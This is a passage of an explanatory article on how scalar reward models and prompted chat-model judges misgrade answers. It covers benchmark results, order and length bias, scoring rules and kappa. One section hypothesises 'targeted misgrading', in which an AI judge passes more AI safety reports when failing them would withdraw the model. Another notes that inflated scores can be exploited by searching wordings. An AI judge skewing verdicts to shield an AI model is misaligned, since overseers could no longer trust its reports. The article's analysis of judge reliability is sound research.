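# How scalar reward models and prompted chat-model judges fail: benchmark results, biases and what their errors look like

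## The two kinds of AI judge and the ways a verdict can be wrong

AI judges are AI systems that grade other AI systems' answers. Developers of large language models use them because human graders are slow and expensive. A judge's verdicts can decide which model ranks higher on a leaderboard, which of several sampled answers a user sees and, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which behaviour training reinforces, so its errors can affect any of these outcomes.

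Most AI judges follow one of two designs. A scalar reward model is a language model trained on preference data to return a single number for an answer. A prompted judge is a general chat model, with no special training in grading, that receives written instructions to compare or score answers and replies in words. Researchers also call scalar reward models classifiers or discriminative judges, and prompted judges generative judges or "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Fine-tuned judges, which are chat models trained further to write verdicts, share traits with both designs and need separate treatment. The fine-tuned judge in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, writes a critique of an answer and then derives a score from the critique.

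### How a scalar reward model produces a score

An ordinary language model ends in a layer that turns its internal state into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a small one that outputs a single number. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes this step. The model usually takes in the prompt and one answer as a single text, and the new layer converts the internal state at the last token into the answer's score, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

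Nobody tells the model what number an answer deserves. The training data consist of answer pairs: two answers to one prompt, one labelled better (chosen) and one worse (rejected). The link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If the chosen answer has score r_c and the rejected answer has score r_r, then

P(chosen preferred) = e^(r_c) / (e^(r_c) + e^(r_r)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_c − r_r)))

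If two answers score 2.0 and 1.0, the predicted probability that a grader prefers the higher-scoring one is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Training minimises the average of −log P over all answer pairs, where P is the predicted probability of the grader's actual choice. In this example, the loss is 0.31 if the grader preferred the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if not.

Each pair corrects the model in proportion to 1 − P. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the correction fades as the model becomes confident, falling to less than 1% of its maximum when the scores differ by 5 in the right direction. When a label is wrong and the model's scores are right, 1 − P is close to 1, so mislabelled pairs have the strongest effect where the model was already correct.

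The formula uses only the gap between scores, so scores of 102.0 and 101.0 also give 73%. A single score therefore cannot be checked on its own, and a scalar reward model's errors are ranking errors, in which a worse answer scores above a better answer to the same prompt.

### How a prompted judge produces a verdict

A prompted judge needs only an instruction. The best-known template comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, who introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions for chat models. Boiled down, their instruction for comparing two answers runs like this:

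> Decide which assistant answered the user's question better. Consider helpfulness, accuracy and detail. Ignore the order, the length and the assistants' names. Explain briefly, then finish with A, B, or C for a tie.

In one example, GPT-4 judged two answers to a question about the total price of five books at $20 each, three at $30 and two at $45. The correct total is $280, but answer A gave $115 and answer B gave $295. GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but it added them up to $295, called answer B accurate and chose it.

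In pairwise scoring, the judge sees two answers together and picks one. In pointwise scoring, it sees each answer alone and gives it a score, for example from 1 to 10. A prompted judge can do either, with or without an explanation. *GRAM* (2025) describes a pairwise judge that gives no explanation. The model reads the prompt and both answers, and the next token it predicts is the verdict.

Pairwise comparison takes many more judgments than pointwise scoring (120 rather than 16 for sixteen answers), but pointwise marks are coarse. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested prompted judges on *REWARDBENCH 2*, a benchmark that asks judges to find the one good answer among four. They asked the judges either to pick the best of the four answers shown together or to mark each answer separately from 1 to 10. With separate marks, the judges often gave several answers the same mark. Scalar reward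 models give such finely graded scores that they nearly always rank one answer above another, even when both are equally good, such as "red" and "green" as colours of the rainbow. Prompted judges can do the same when forced to choose. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models grade 29 closely matched pairs. The models still picked winners, although their own pointwise marks differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 on average.

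### The differences that affect errors

| | Scalar reward model | Prompted judge |
|---|---|---|
| Training for the task | Answer pairs with a better and a worse label | General chat training, none in grading |
| Answers in view | One | One, two or more |
| Reasoning before the verdict | None | Optional, from a sentence to a long chain |
| Instructions and context | The prompt and the answer only | Also criteria, reference answers, remarks about the answers or their authors |
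| Second run on the same input | Normally the same score | Can differ |

The difference in each row affects which errors a judge can make. A reward model learns regularities in its labels, including those unrelated to quality. If the labellers picked the longer answer more often than it deserved, length predicts the label, and training rewards the model for using it. A prompted judge isn't trained on such a dataset, but in many cases its general training also included human preferences, so it may have acquired similar biases. Order effects can arise only when a judge sees several answers at once, so a scalar model that scores answers separately can't have them. A sentence such as "most people prefer answer B" can sway a judge only if it is in the judge's input.

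Reasoning gives a prompted judge a chance to check an answer before grading it, but makes it slower. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that fine-tuned judges that reason first are about 100 times slower than scalar models, which use roughly the computation of one token to produce a score. The paper's own scalar models are an exception to one line in the table, because they take in a written principle along with the prompt and answer. Their score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" as a reply to whether the answer meets the principle. A scalar model can therefore take instructions, though most scalar reward models work without them.

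### Lack of ability, noise, bias and targeted misgrading

Some verdicts are wrong because the judge cannot tell which answer is right. For example, a judge that cannot follow a proof will not find its false step. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls these failures judgment errors and separates them from biases, where something irrelevant to the task changes the verdict. One can test for bias by changing one irrelevant feature of the answers while keeping their substance fixed. If the verdict changes in a consistent direction, lack of ability alone does not explain it.

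A judge can, however, misgrade answers to a problem it is able to solve. GPT-4 solved the arithmetic problem about books when Zheng and colleagues posed it as an ordinary question, and went wrong only when it was shown the two answers. On ten mathematics questions, each graded in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 gradings with the default instruction, in 6 when told to solve the problem first, and in 3 when given its own earlier solution as a reference. The sample is tiny and the model dates from 2023, but much of the apparent inability came from how the judge went about grading. These remedies are not available for a conventional scalar reward model, which cannot write out a solution before scoring.

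Lack of ability is a cause of error, while the other three terms describe patterns of error over many verdicts. A judge that cannot solve a problem may produce any of these patterns. For example, it may effectively guess, or it may rely on surface features.

**Noise** is error with no stable direction, so it averages out over many cases. Suppose a judge grades 1,000 answer pairs and gets 100 wrong. It picks the longer answer in 52 of those and the shorter in 48, and the mistakes split just as evenly by tone, formatting and author. These errors lower the judge's accuracy but don't favor any style of answer.

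**Bias** is error that consistently favors or penalizes a feature irrelevant to the task. Suppose 85 of the 100 wrong answers the judge picked have section headings, and adding headings to a wrong answer, without changing the rest of the text, often makes it win. Averaging over more data will not remove this bias, and a model trained on the judge's verdicts could learn to add headings.

**Targeted misgrading** is error that depends on who or what benefits from the verdict, when the features of the answer are held fixed. Suppose a judge grades the same 200 safety reports on an AI model twice, and the second time the instruction adds that a failing grade will lead the developer to withdraw the model. If 60 reports fail in the first round and 35 in the second, the judge may simply be more lenient whenever the stakes are high. But if more than 60 fail when the instruction is changed to say that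 a failing grade keeps the model in service, the errors depend on what the verdict leads to. The term describes a pattern of verdicts, whether or not the judge intends it. A scalar reward model could in principle show the same pattern, for instance because somebody tampered with its training labels, but only if the prompt or the answer carries some sign of who benefits.

### What a second run changes

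A reward model computes its score in one pass, with no sampling, so the same prompt and answer normally get the same score every time. Suppose the model scores one wording of a wrong answer 0.8 too high for no identifiable reason. Such errors cancel out over thousands of answers, so they are noise by the definition above, but that wording will keep its inflated score each time it is judged. Anyone who tries enough wordings and keeps the highest scorer has a good chance of finding that one or one like it, which matters whenever the judge is used to select answers or train a model.

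A prompted judge usually samples its words, and a setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which repeated runs gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. In Yagubyan's experiment, with 50 runs per question at temperature 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. The order of the answers also varied at random between runs, so this figure reflects both sampling and answer order. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, but it gave the same judgment on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

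Part of the error in a sampled verdict therefore varies from run to run, and grading again can expose it. The rest persists across runs. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that temperature accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variation between reruns, depending on the judge. Temperature had little effect on how harshly each judge marked. For all 11 judges, the average mark shifted by no more than 9 points on a 1,000-point scale between temperature 0 and 0.7. Averaging many runs of a harsh judge reduces the random variation in its marks but does not correct its harshness.

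### Three standards of correctness

To call a verdict wrong, a researcher needs something to check it against. The three common choices are an answer that a procedure can verify, the preference of human graders, and a label from another AI.

A verdict can be wrong even when the answer is verifiable. For instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", Malik and colleagues ran a small program that checks compliance. The program checks nothing else, so a dull answer without the letter beats a good one that contains it. They therefore took all four candidates for a prompt from the same model, dropped the constraints that damaged quality most, and read the examples by hand. For mathematics questions, they took the reference answer from a majority vote among several models' solutions and used another model to check which candidates matched it. Neither step was fully reliable, so they also inspected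 every item. Even a sound check of the final answer can pass a solution whose reasoning is wrong.

Human preference can serve as the standard for questions that have no single right answer, but people disagree. In Zheng and colleagues' data, two human graders agreed on 81% of non-tied votes, and on 63% when ties were included. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, put the ceiling on accuracy for some older preference test sets at 60% to 70% because of such disagreement, so a judge that scores 68% there may have little room to improve. Using human preference as the standard can also hide bias, because if graders overrate long answers, a judge that does the same counts as accurate. Zheng and colleagues also found that graders' votes were not firm. When shown a GPT-4 judgment that contradicted their own, graders considered it reasonable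 in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

AI labels are cheap, but the labeller can make the same mistakes as the judge under test. For questions of fact, Malik and colleagues had GPT-4o sort answers into accurate and inaccurate, asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to pick the most accurate answer in each set of four, and discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. Mistakes common to both models survive that filter, and the discarded items probably include many of the hardest ones. The team also trained its own reward models using two preference sets, one of which, the Tulu mix, consists of 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o. A reward model trained on the Tulu mix scored 74.3% on the factual questions, while one built from the same 8-billion-parameter starting model but trained on the other set, Skywork, scored 62.9%. The Tulu data may teach more about facts,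 but some of the gap could also come from agreement with GPT-4o, and the benchmark score cannot separate the two.

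## Scoring both kinds of judge on the same answer pairs

Comparing the accuracy of the two kinds of judge requires answer pairs that both can grade and labels that do not depend on taste. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) assembled 350 such pairs and tested scalar reward models, prompted judges and fine-tuned judges on them. Small reward models scored higher than much larger chat models, but the test was not quite the same for both kinds.

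### How JudgeBench is built

The team started from exam and contest questions with known answers and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They dropped every question it always got right or always got wrong. For each remaining question, they paired one right answer with one wrong one. They expected these pairs to be hard to judge because a model that solves a problem only some of the time would also struggle to tell its good solutions from its bad ones.

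Taking both answers from one model also gives them a shared style. The right answers average 562 tokens and the wrong ones 561, so a judge gains nothing by preferring longer answers. The automatic checkers had marked some correct solutions wrong over small formatting errors, which a judge could have learned to spot. To remove this shortcut, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini also check every solution, regardless of format, and discarded the answers on which it disagreed with the automatic checker.

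The finished set has 154 pairs on college-level knowledge in 14 disciplines, 98 on logic and reasoning puzzles, 56 on competition mathematics and 42 on programming contest problems. The main prompted judges wrote their own solution first, then compared the two answers, and could call a tie. The reward models scored each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score counted as the model's choice.

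| Judge | Kind | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Prompted | 38.3 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 33.3 | 40.9 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Prompted | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | Reasoning judge | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 59.1 | 64.3 | 76.8 | 50.0 | 62.3 |
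| InternLM2-20B-Reward | Scalar | 62.3 | 69.4 | 66.1 | 50.0 | 63.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |

These percentages date from 2024 and early 2025. Taken at face value, they put a reward model with 8 billion parameters ahead of GPT-4o, and 21 points ahead of the chat model that its developer, Skywork, built it from. All five reward models that the team tested scored between 59% and 64%. With 350 pairs, scores in that range have a margin of error of about plus or minus 5 points, so the five cannot be ranked.

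The reward models are weak at coding. Four of the five picked the right program in 21 of 42 pairs, as expected from guessing, and the fifth did so in 23. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the models may have some real skill, but these scores don't show it. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before giving its verdict, got all 42 right.

How much reasoning helps depends on the subject. On the reasoning puzzles, o3-mini scored 69% at low effort, 87% at medium and 90% at high, but on knowledge questions it scored 63%, 62% and 68%. Longer reasoning can solve a puzzle about who lives in which house, but it helps less when the model never learned the fact it needs. The best reward model comes within 5 points of o3-mini at high effort on knowledge (63%) and within 4 on maths, but trails it by 20 points on the puzzles and 45 on coding.

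Tan and colleagues also had four of the chat models solve the questions themselves. Overall, solving and judging accuracy were correlated. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.6% and 64.3%. In coding, however, Claude solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly, and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 64% and judged 26%. The team concluded that code is harder to evaluate than to write. They may be right, but the scoring was also stricter for judges, who had to be right twice instead of once.

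### Right once or right twice

Prompted judges can change their verdict when the two answers swap places, so Tan and colleagues showed them every pair in both orders. A pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and calls a tie the other time. A reward model scores each answer separately, so it needs only one correct ranking.

The same score therefore means different things for the two kinds of judge. A prompted judge that picks one of the two answers at random each time is right both times on 25% of pairs. One that always picks the first answer scores 0%, because its two verdicts contradict each other on every pair. One that picks at random between the first answer, the second and a tie scores 33%. A reward model that outputs random numbers scores 50%.

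Tan and colleagues nevertheless use 50% as the random baseline for all judges. They therefore describe GPT-4o as no better than guessing when it had to name a winner without explanation, because it scored 50.9%. Under their own scoring rule, random guessing would score about half that. With the same bare prompt, Mistral-7B behaved much like the always-first judge, picking the first answer in 624 of 700 verdicts and scoring 7.4%.

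Suppose a prompted judge grades 100 pairs in both orders. It is right both times on 45 pairs, wrong both times on 20, and gives contradictory verdicts on 35. By JudgeBench's rule, its accuracy is 45%. But 45 × 2 + 35 = 125 of its 200 verdicts are correct, or 62.5%. A reward model that ranks 62.5% of pairs correctly would appear to lead by 17.5 points, although its individual verdicts are no more reliable.

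Both figures are correct. Someone who runs the judge once per pair, in random order, should expect 62.5% accuracy. Running both orders and discarding the contradictions leaves 65 pairs, and the judge is right on 45 of them (69%). The both-orders rule is a sensible standard for comparing prompted judges with each other, but the resulting scores can't be compared with a reward model's.

The conversion is exact for one model, a fine-tuned judge that Skywork built on Llama-3.1-8B, because it named a winner in all 700 of its verdicts. It was right in both orders on 53.4% of pairs and changed its choice with the order on 18.9%, so 62.9% of its verdicts were correct. Skywork's reward model, built on the same Llama model, scored 62.3%. The two are nearly level on this measure, although the published table puts the judge nine points behind.

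Tan and colleagues do not report how often the plain Llama-3.1-8B contradicted itself. Leaving ties aside, its accuracy per verdict could be anywhere from 40.9%, if it never contradicted itself, to 70.4%, if every failure was a contradiction. *Reliability without Validity*, a 2026 audit of prompted judges, found that Qwen 3 8B, a chat model of the same size, changed its verdict on 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs when the order of the answers changed. At that rate, Llama's accuracy would be about 59%, which is 3 points behind the reward model rather than 21. This rough estimate relies on a rate measured with a different model and prompt, so it shows only that most of the gap could come from the scoring.

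The audit also includes the most recent JudgeBench scores for prompted judges, from March and April 2026. Its accuracy figures come from showing each pair of answers in a single order. Subtracting half the share of verdicts that change when the order is swapped gives an approximate score under Tan and colleagues' rule.

| Prompted judge | Accuracy, one order | Verdict changes with order | Approximate both-orders score |
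|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% | 36.7% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6% | 38.0% | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 25.3% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 10.5% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 2.2% | 95% |

The conversion ignores ties and assumes that the single order did not happen to favour the judge. For GPT-4o-mini it gives 49%, close to the 50% that Tan and colleagues got when they tested the model in both orders with a different prompt.

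GPT-4o scored 66.7% in the audit, so on a one-verdict basis it is level with or slightly ahead of the 2024 reward models, whereas it is behind them in the JudgeBench table. The strongest prompted judges have since scored far higher, even though the auditors switched off or cut short their built-in reasoning to keep the judges comparable, so the scores may understate what these models can do. The audit included no scalar reward models, so it cannot show how much those have improved over the same period.

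JudgeBench is also uneven because its wrong answers are GPT-4o's own mistakes, which GPT-4o is badly placed to notice. Tan and colleagues tested this by building 270 more pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% on the standard set to 44.8% on the new pairs. GPT-4o's score also fell, from 56.6% to 53.9%, probably because Claude's mistakes are subtler in general. But Claude's drop of almost 20 points suggests that GPT-4o's score on the standard set is also lower than it would be on equally subtle mistakes by another model.

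### Accuracy by subject on RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, needs no both-orders rule. Most of the test has one good answer among four, so guessing yields 25% there. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six subjects: factuality (475), precise instruction following (160), maths (183), safety (450), focus (495) and ties (102). About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, whereas many older benchmarks reuse questions from well-known tests, which a judge's developers may already have trained on. The overall score is the average of the six subject scores, so one "ties" item weighs almost five times as much as one "focus" item.

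In the safety subject, the good answer usually declines a harmful request, such as one for a guide to building a homemade tattoo gun, and the three bad answers comply. For focus, the team had a language model alter the user's question slightly and used the answers to the altered questions as the bad ones. In one example, the good answer covers the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the bad answers include well-written ones on its environmental effects and on American public opinion.

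| Judge | Kind | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Prompted | 67.4 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 84.1 | 80.9 | 77.7 |
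| Claude Opus 4 | Prompted | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 73.3 | 54.4 | 75.0 | 90.3 | 92.1 | 67.2 | 75.4 |

The scores are from 2025, and newer models have since succeeded both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The best reward model in the table beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by 18 points on focus and 9 on safety, but trails it by 12 on maths. Reward models may be good at recognising appropriate answers and prompted judges at checking correct ones, though the evidence is stronger for some parts of that conclusion than for others.

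The maths advantage comes from the two Gemini models. Both Claude models score about 75%, slightly below the best reward model. Reasoning is a likely explanation. The settings listed in *Reliability without Validity* show that the auditors had to turn reasoning off or down for the Gemini 2.5 models, while Claude models reason at length only on request. If Malik and colleagues kept the default settings, the Gemini models reasoned through the problems and the Claude models did not. Maths scores would then depend on whether a judge works the problem out, rather than on whether it is a reward model or a chat model.

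Part of the safety gap may come from the companies' own content filters, which Malik and colleagues note may have interfered with some of the safety requests to prompted judges. A difference of 8.6 points on 450 prompts is about 39 prompts, so relatively few blocked requests could produce it. However, all four prompted judges score between 88% and 91%, and nearly all the leading reward models score higher.

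Focus and safety scores also depend heavily on the reward model's training data. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from the same starting model. The one trained on the Tulu mix scored 71.3% on focus and 81.1% on safety, while the one trained on the Skywork set scored 93.7% and 88.0%. Their maths scores were close (62.3% and 60.7%). Changing the starting model did affect maths. On the same Skywork data, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 71.6%, higher than the 69.9% of their reward model built on a Llama with 70 billion parameters. A scalar model's 98% on focus therefore largely reflects its training data and could drop a long way with other data. Its skill at maths seems to come from the chat model it started as.

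A separate concern is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's factuality score could be inflated, because the labels are those on which it and GPT-4o agreed. But Claude picked the labelled answer in only 73.3% of cases on the finished test, although it had agreed with every label during construction. The instructions differed, since the labelling step asked for the most accurate answer and the test asked for the best one or for a separate score for each. Even so, this much disagreement with its own earlier choices means that Claude got little visible benefit from helping to choose the labels, and that its agreement was weaker evidence of their accuracy than it might seem.

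The mistakes in this subject are also partly artificial, since in more than half of the items the wrong answers come from models instructed to insert subtle errors. Malik and colleagues found that reward models had more trouble when all the wrong answers contained natural mistakes, so the published scores probably overstate how well these models work in everyday use.

Finally, the team tried two prompts on each prompted judge and published only the better result, but scored each reward model only once. If the two prompts were equally good, picking the higher score would add roughly half a point to the average by chance, which is too little to change the overall result. The gain is much larger when one prompt format suits a judge badly, but then using the better result makes the comparison fairer.

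### Why the leaderboards disagree

The original RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) is made of answer pairs from existing datasets in four areas: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. Scalar models, or classifiers, took most of the top places. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He et al., 2026) lists original RewardBench scores of 95.1% for the reward model INF-ORM, 86.7% for GPT-4o and 84.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

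There is some reason to doubt that lead. Tan and colleagues point out that the strongest model scored 97% on the maths and code pairs in RewardBench, whereas no reward model scored above 64% overall on JudgeBench. They suspect contamination, because developers commonly train reward models on PRM800K, the dataset behind the maths pairs. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench matched less closely for other developers' reward models than for the team's own, which would happen if some developers had tuned their models to the first version. The lead has since disappeared. In the 2026 audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the better answer in 95.6% of RewardBench pairs, and seven other prompted judges scored above 93.5%.

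Even in 2024, chat models could outscore reward models. For *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2024) collected real user requests in 49 scenarios, had 14 models answer them, and tested judges on more than 18,000 pairs of answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4o came first with an overall score of 73.8%, followed by the chat model Qwen2-72B (72.3%) and the reward model Starling-RM-34B (71.2%). Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on JudgeBench, scored 60.2% here, ten points behind Claude.

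The labels partly explain this. GPT-4 Turbo scored every answer in RMB, so the benchmark in effect tested how often GPT-4o agreed with a closely related model. When human annotators compared 200 of the pairs, they agreed with GPT-4 Turbo on 75% of the helpfulness pairs and 78% of the harmlessness pairs. But the relationship between the two GPT models cannot explain why Qwen2-72B came second. The benchmarks also differ in subject matter, since most of RMB concerns whether an answer serves the user or handles a risky request with care, while JudgeBench concerns whether the final result is correct.

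RMB helps with the earlier problem because its pairwise accuracy counts one verdict per pair for both kinds of judge. Prompted as a judge, Llama-3.1-8B chose correctly in 67.5% of helpfulness pairs and 65.3% of harmlessness pairs. Skywork's reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B scored 78.1% and 75.9%. Preference training therefore gave the small model an advantage of about 11 points on each goal, which is only half the gap in the JudgeBench table.

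The other half of Zhou and colleagues' overall score is less fair to prompted judges. It requires a judge to prefer the best answer to each of at least two worse answers. With two worse answers, a reward model that scores at random ranks the best one first a third of the time, while a prompted judge that chooses at random in each comparison picks it both times only a quarter of the time. The relative gap grows with the number of worse answers.

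Huang and colleagues' own benchmark covers much longer answers than usual, averaging about 3,000 tokens. In four subjects (open questions, answers based on retrieved documents, chat and writing), the judge must find the best of four answers. The mathematics section has 458 pairs of right and wrong solutions. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the labels for the first four subjects, and the mathematics labels came from existing verification methods.

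Huang and colleagues report that most classifiers reach only about 70% on mathematics, which matches their results: the 16 classifiers range from 65% to 79% and average 70%. They also report that generative models exceed 90%, but only Gemini 2.5 Flash does, with 90.2%. The other five generative models score between 70% and 80%, and a Skywork reward model with 3 billion parameters (78.7%) beats four of them. The Gemini models also scored well above everything else in maths on RewardBench 2. Huang and colleagues credit step-by-step reasoning for the generative models' advantage. They may well be right, but this explanation applies only to judges that reason at length, not to every judge that can write text.

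Their other main finding, that classifiers do better overall, is also weaker than it sounds. The 3-billion-parameter Skywork model leads GPT-4.1 by only 74.9% to 74.6%, and that lead comes from the open questions, on which it scores 87.5% and GPT-4.1 scores 58.0%. A second Skywork model scores 85.9% on those questions, and no other judge in the table exceeds 62%. Something in the Skywork models' training probably matches that subject's data or labels, since two models from one developer lead all the others by about 25 points in that subject alone. On answers based on retrieved documents, both score about 57%, below nearly all the other judges.

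The format affected scores more than the kind of judge did. When Huang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash mark each answer separately, as a reward model must, its overall score dropped from 73.6% to 40.8%, and GPT-4o's dropped from 60.9% to 41.1%. The scores fell because the chat models' coarse marks produced ties, and the team counted any tie with the best answer as an error. Many fine-tuned judges had learned only to compare two answers, and one of them returned no valid verdict on 69% of the items when it had to choose among four.

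Huang and colleagues then tested where in a long answer each kind of judge misses errors. They generated answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and inserted false or harmful statements at different points. The better version of each answer got a similar but harmless statement in the same place, so the presence of an insertion did not reveal which version was worse. They tested one judge of each kind on 7,200 such pairs. GPT-4o did well on short answers but worse on longer ones, and it missed errors in the middle more often than those near the beginning or end. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model handled long answers much better, but it caught errors most reliably near the end.

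The researchers suggest that the reward model learned this from its training pairs. The two texts in a pair start with the same prompt and differ only later, so the later part matters most for telling them apart. Whatever the reason, two judges with equal accuracy could miss different errors in the same long report. The reward model would be more likely to miss a false statement in the opening paragraph, and GPT-4o would be more likely to miss one halfway through. The experiment tested only one model of each kind, so it cannot show that this holds for reward models and prompted judges in general.

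### Correcting for lucky guesses

Raw accuracy includes the verdicts a judge would get right by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, takes them out:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement between judge and labels, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge gave its verdicts at random but in the same proportions. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

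Suppose the first answer is better in 50 of 100 pairs, and a judge picks the first answer 60 times and agrees with the labels on 80 pairs. By chance, the label and the judge's pick would both be the first answer with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and both be the second with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so p_e is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means the judge's agreement with the labels is 60% of the way from chance to perfect.

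The correction for chance agreement matters most when the labels are lopsided. RewardBench's standard set-up for chat models puts the better answer first in every pair. A judge whose position bias leads it to pick the first answer 90% of the time has a raw agreement of 90%. Its expected agreement is also 90%, so its kappa is zero. An excellent judge would also get a kappa of zero, because kappa can't distinguish skill from a habit of picking the first answer when that answer is always the better one. *Reliability without Validity* therefore shuffled the order before running its 21 judges, and got kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

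They report that raw agreement exceeds kappa for every judge on all three benchmarks. The gap averages about 10 points on RewardBench, 24 on JudgeBench and 39 on MT-Bench, the set of open-ended questions with human votes. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, agrees with the human graders on 84.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, but its kappa is 0.51.

Much of the gap between raw agreement and kappa follows from how kappa is calculated. With two equally common labels, kappa is twice the accuracy minus one, so a judge at 95% has a gap of 5 points and one at 66% has a gap of 34. A large gap is therefore another sign of a weak judge or a hard test, not a separate fault. The MT-Bench gap also reflects more than chance. Human graders there could call a tie, and even with three equally likely labels, 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The raw figure excludes comparisons that graders called a tie, but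 kappa appears to include them, so a judge that names a winner in those comparisons can lower its kappa even if it isn't guessing. "Overstated by 39 points" therefore exaggerates the effect of chance alone.

The JudgeBench figures for the top two judges also call for caution. Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of 96.4% should correspond to a kappa of about 0.93, but its reported kappa is 0.84. Claude Opus 4.6 has slightly lower raw agreement but a higher kappa, 0.88. The two measures can't have been calculated from exactly the same verdicts, so it's unclear which judge ranks first.

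The same correction makes scores comparable across tests with different guessing rates. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.8% on JudgeBench's maths pairs, where guessing yields 50%, and 62.8% on the maths in RewardBench 2, where guessing yields 25%. Measured as a share of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, the results are 0.54 and 0.50, so the model does about equally well on both.

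No correction can fix a benchmark that tests the wrong thing. The 21 judges' kappas range from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, where the standard is human preference, and from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, where the standard is a correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so someone who chose it for its agreement with people and then used it to grade mathematics or code would have picked one of the weakest judges in the group.

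## Measuring length bias

A judge's accuracy doesn't show whether it favours long answers. A positive correlation between answer length and the judge's scores is weak evidence of bias, because longer answers are often better. They may cover more of the question or show working that a short answer leaves out. People favour them too. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had annotators compare 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. On average, the annotators preferred the longer answer 60.2% of the time, with ties split evenly between the two answers. A judge that copied all their verdicts would show a correlation with length without adding any bias of its own.

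A judge whose verdicts show no correlation with answer length can still be biased. If the longer answers in a test are better on average, the judge is probably underrating some of them.

### Separating length from quality

One improvement is to calculate the correlation separately for each prompt and then average the results. Suppose a reward model scores three answers to each of two questions:

| Question | Lengths in words | Scores |
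|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of Australia? | 20, 40, 60 | 3, 2, 1 |
| What caused the First World War? | 300, 320, 340 | 8, 7, 6 |

Within each question, longer answers get lower scores, and the correlation between length and score is −1. Across all six answers, the correlation is +0.91, because the history question has both longer answers and higher scores. The model ranks the shortest answer first for both questions, so the pooled correlation is not evidence that it favours length. Only differences between scores for the same prompt are meaningful.

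A within-prompt correlation still mixes length with quality, because the longest answer to a question may also be the most complete. Regression can hold quality fixed. For each pair of answers A and B, a researcher records the difference in length, ΔL, and the difference in quality, ΔQ, using an independent standard such as human ratings or a check of the final result. The researcher then fits

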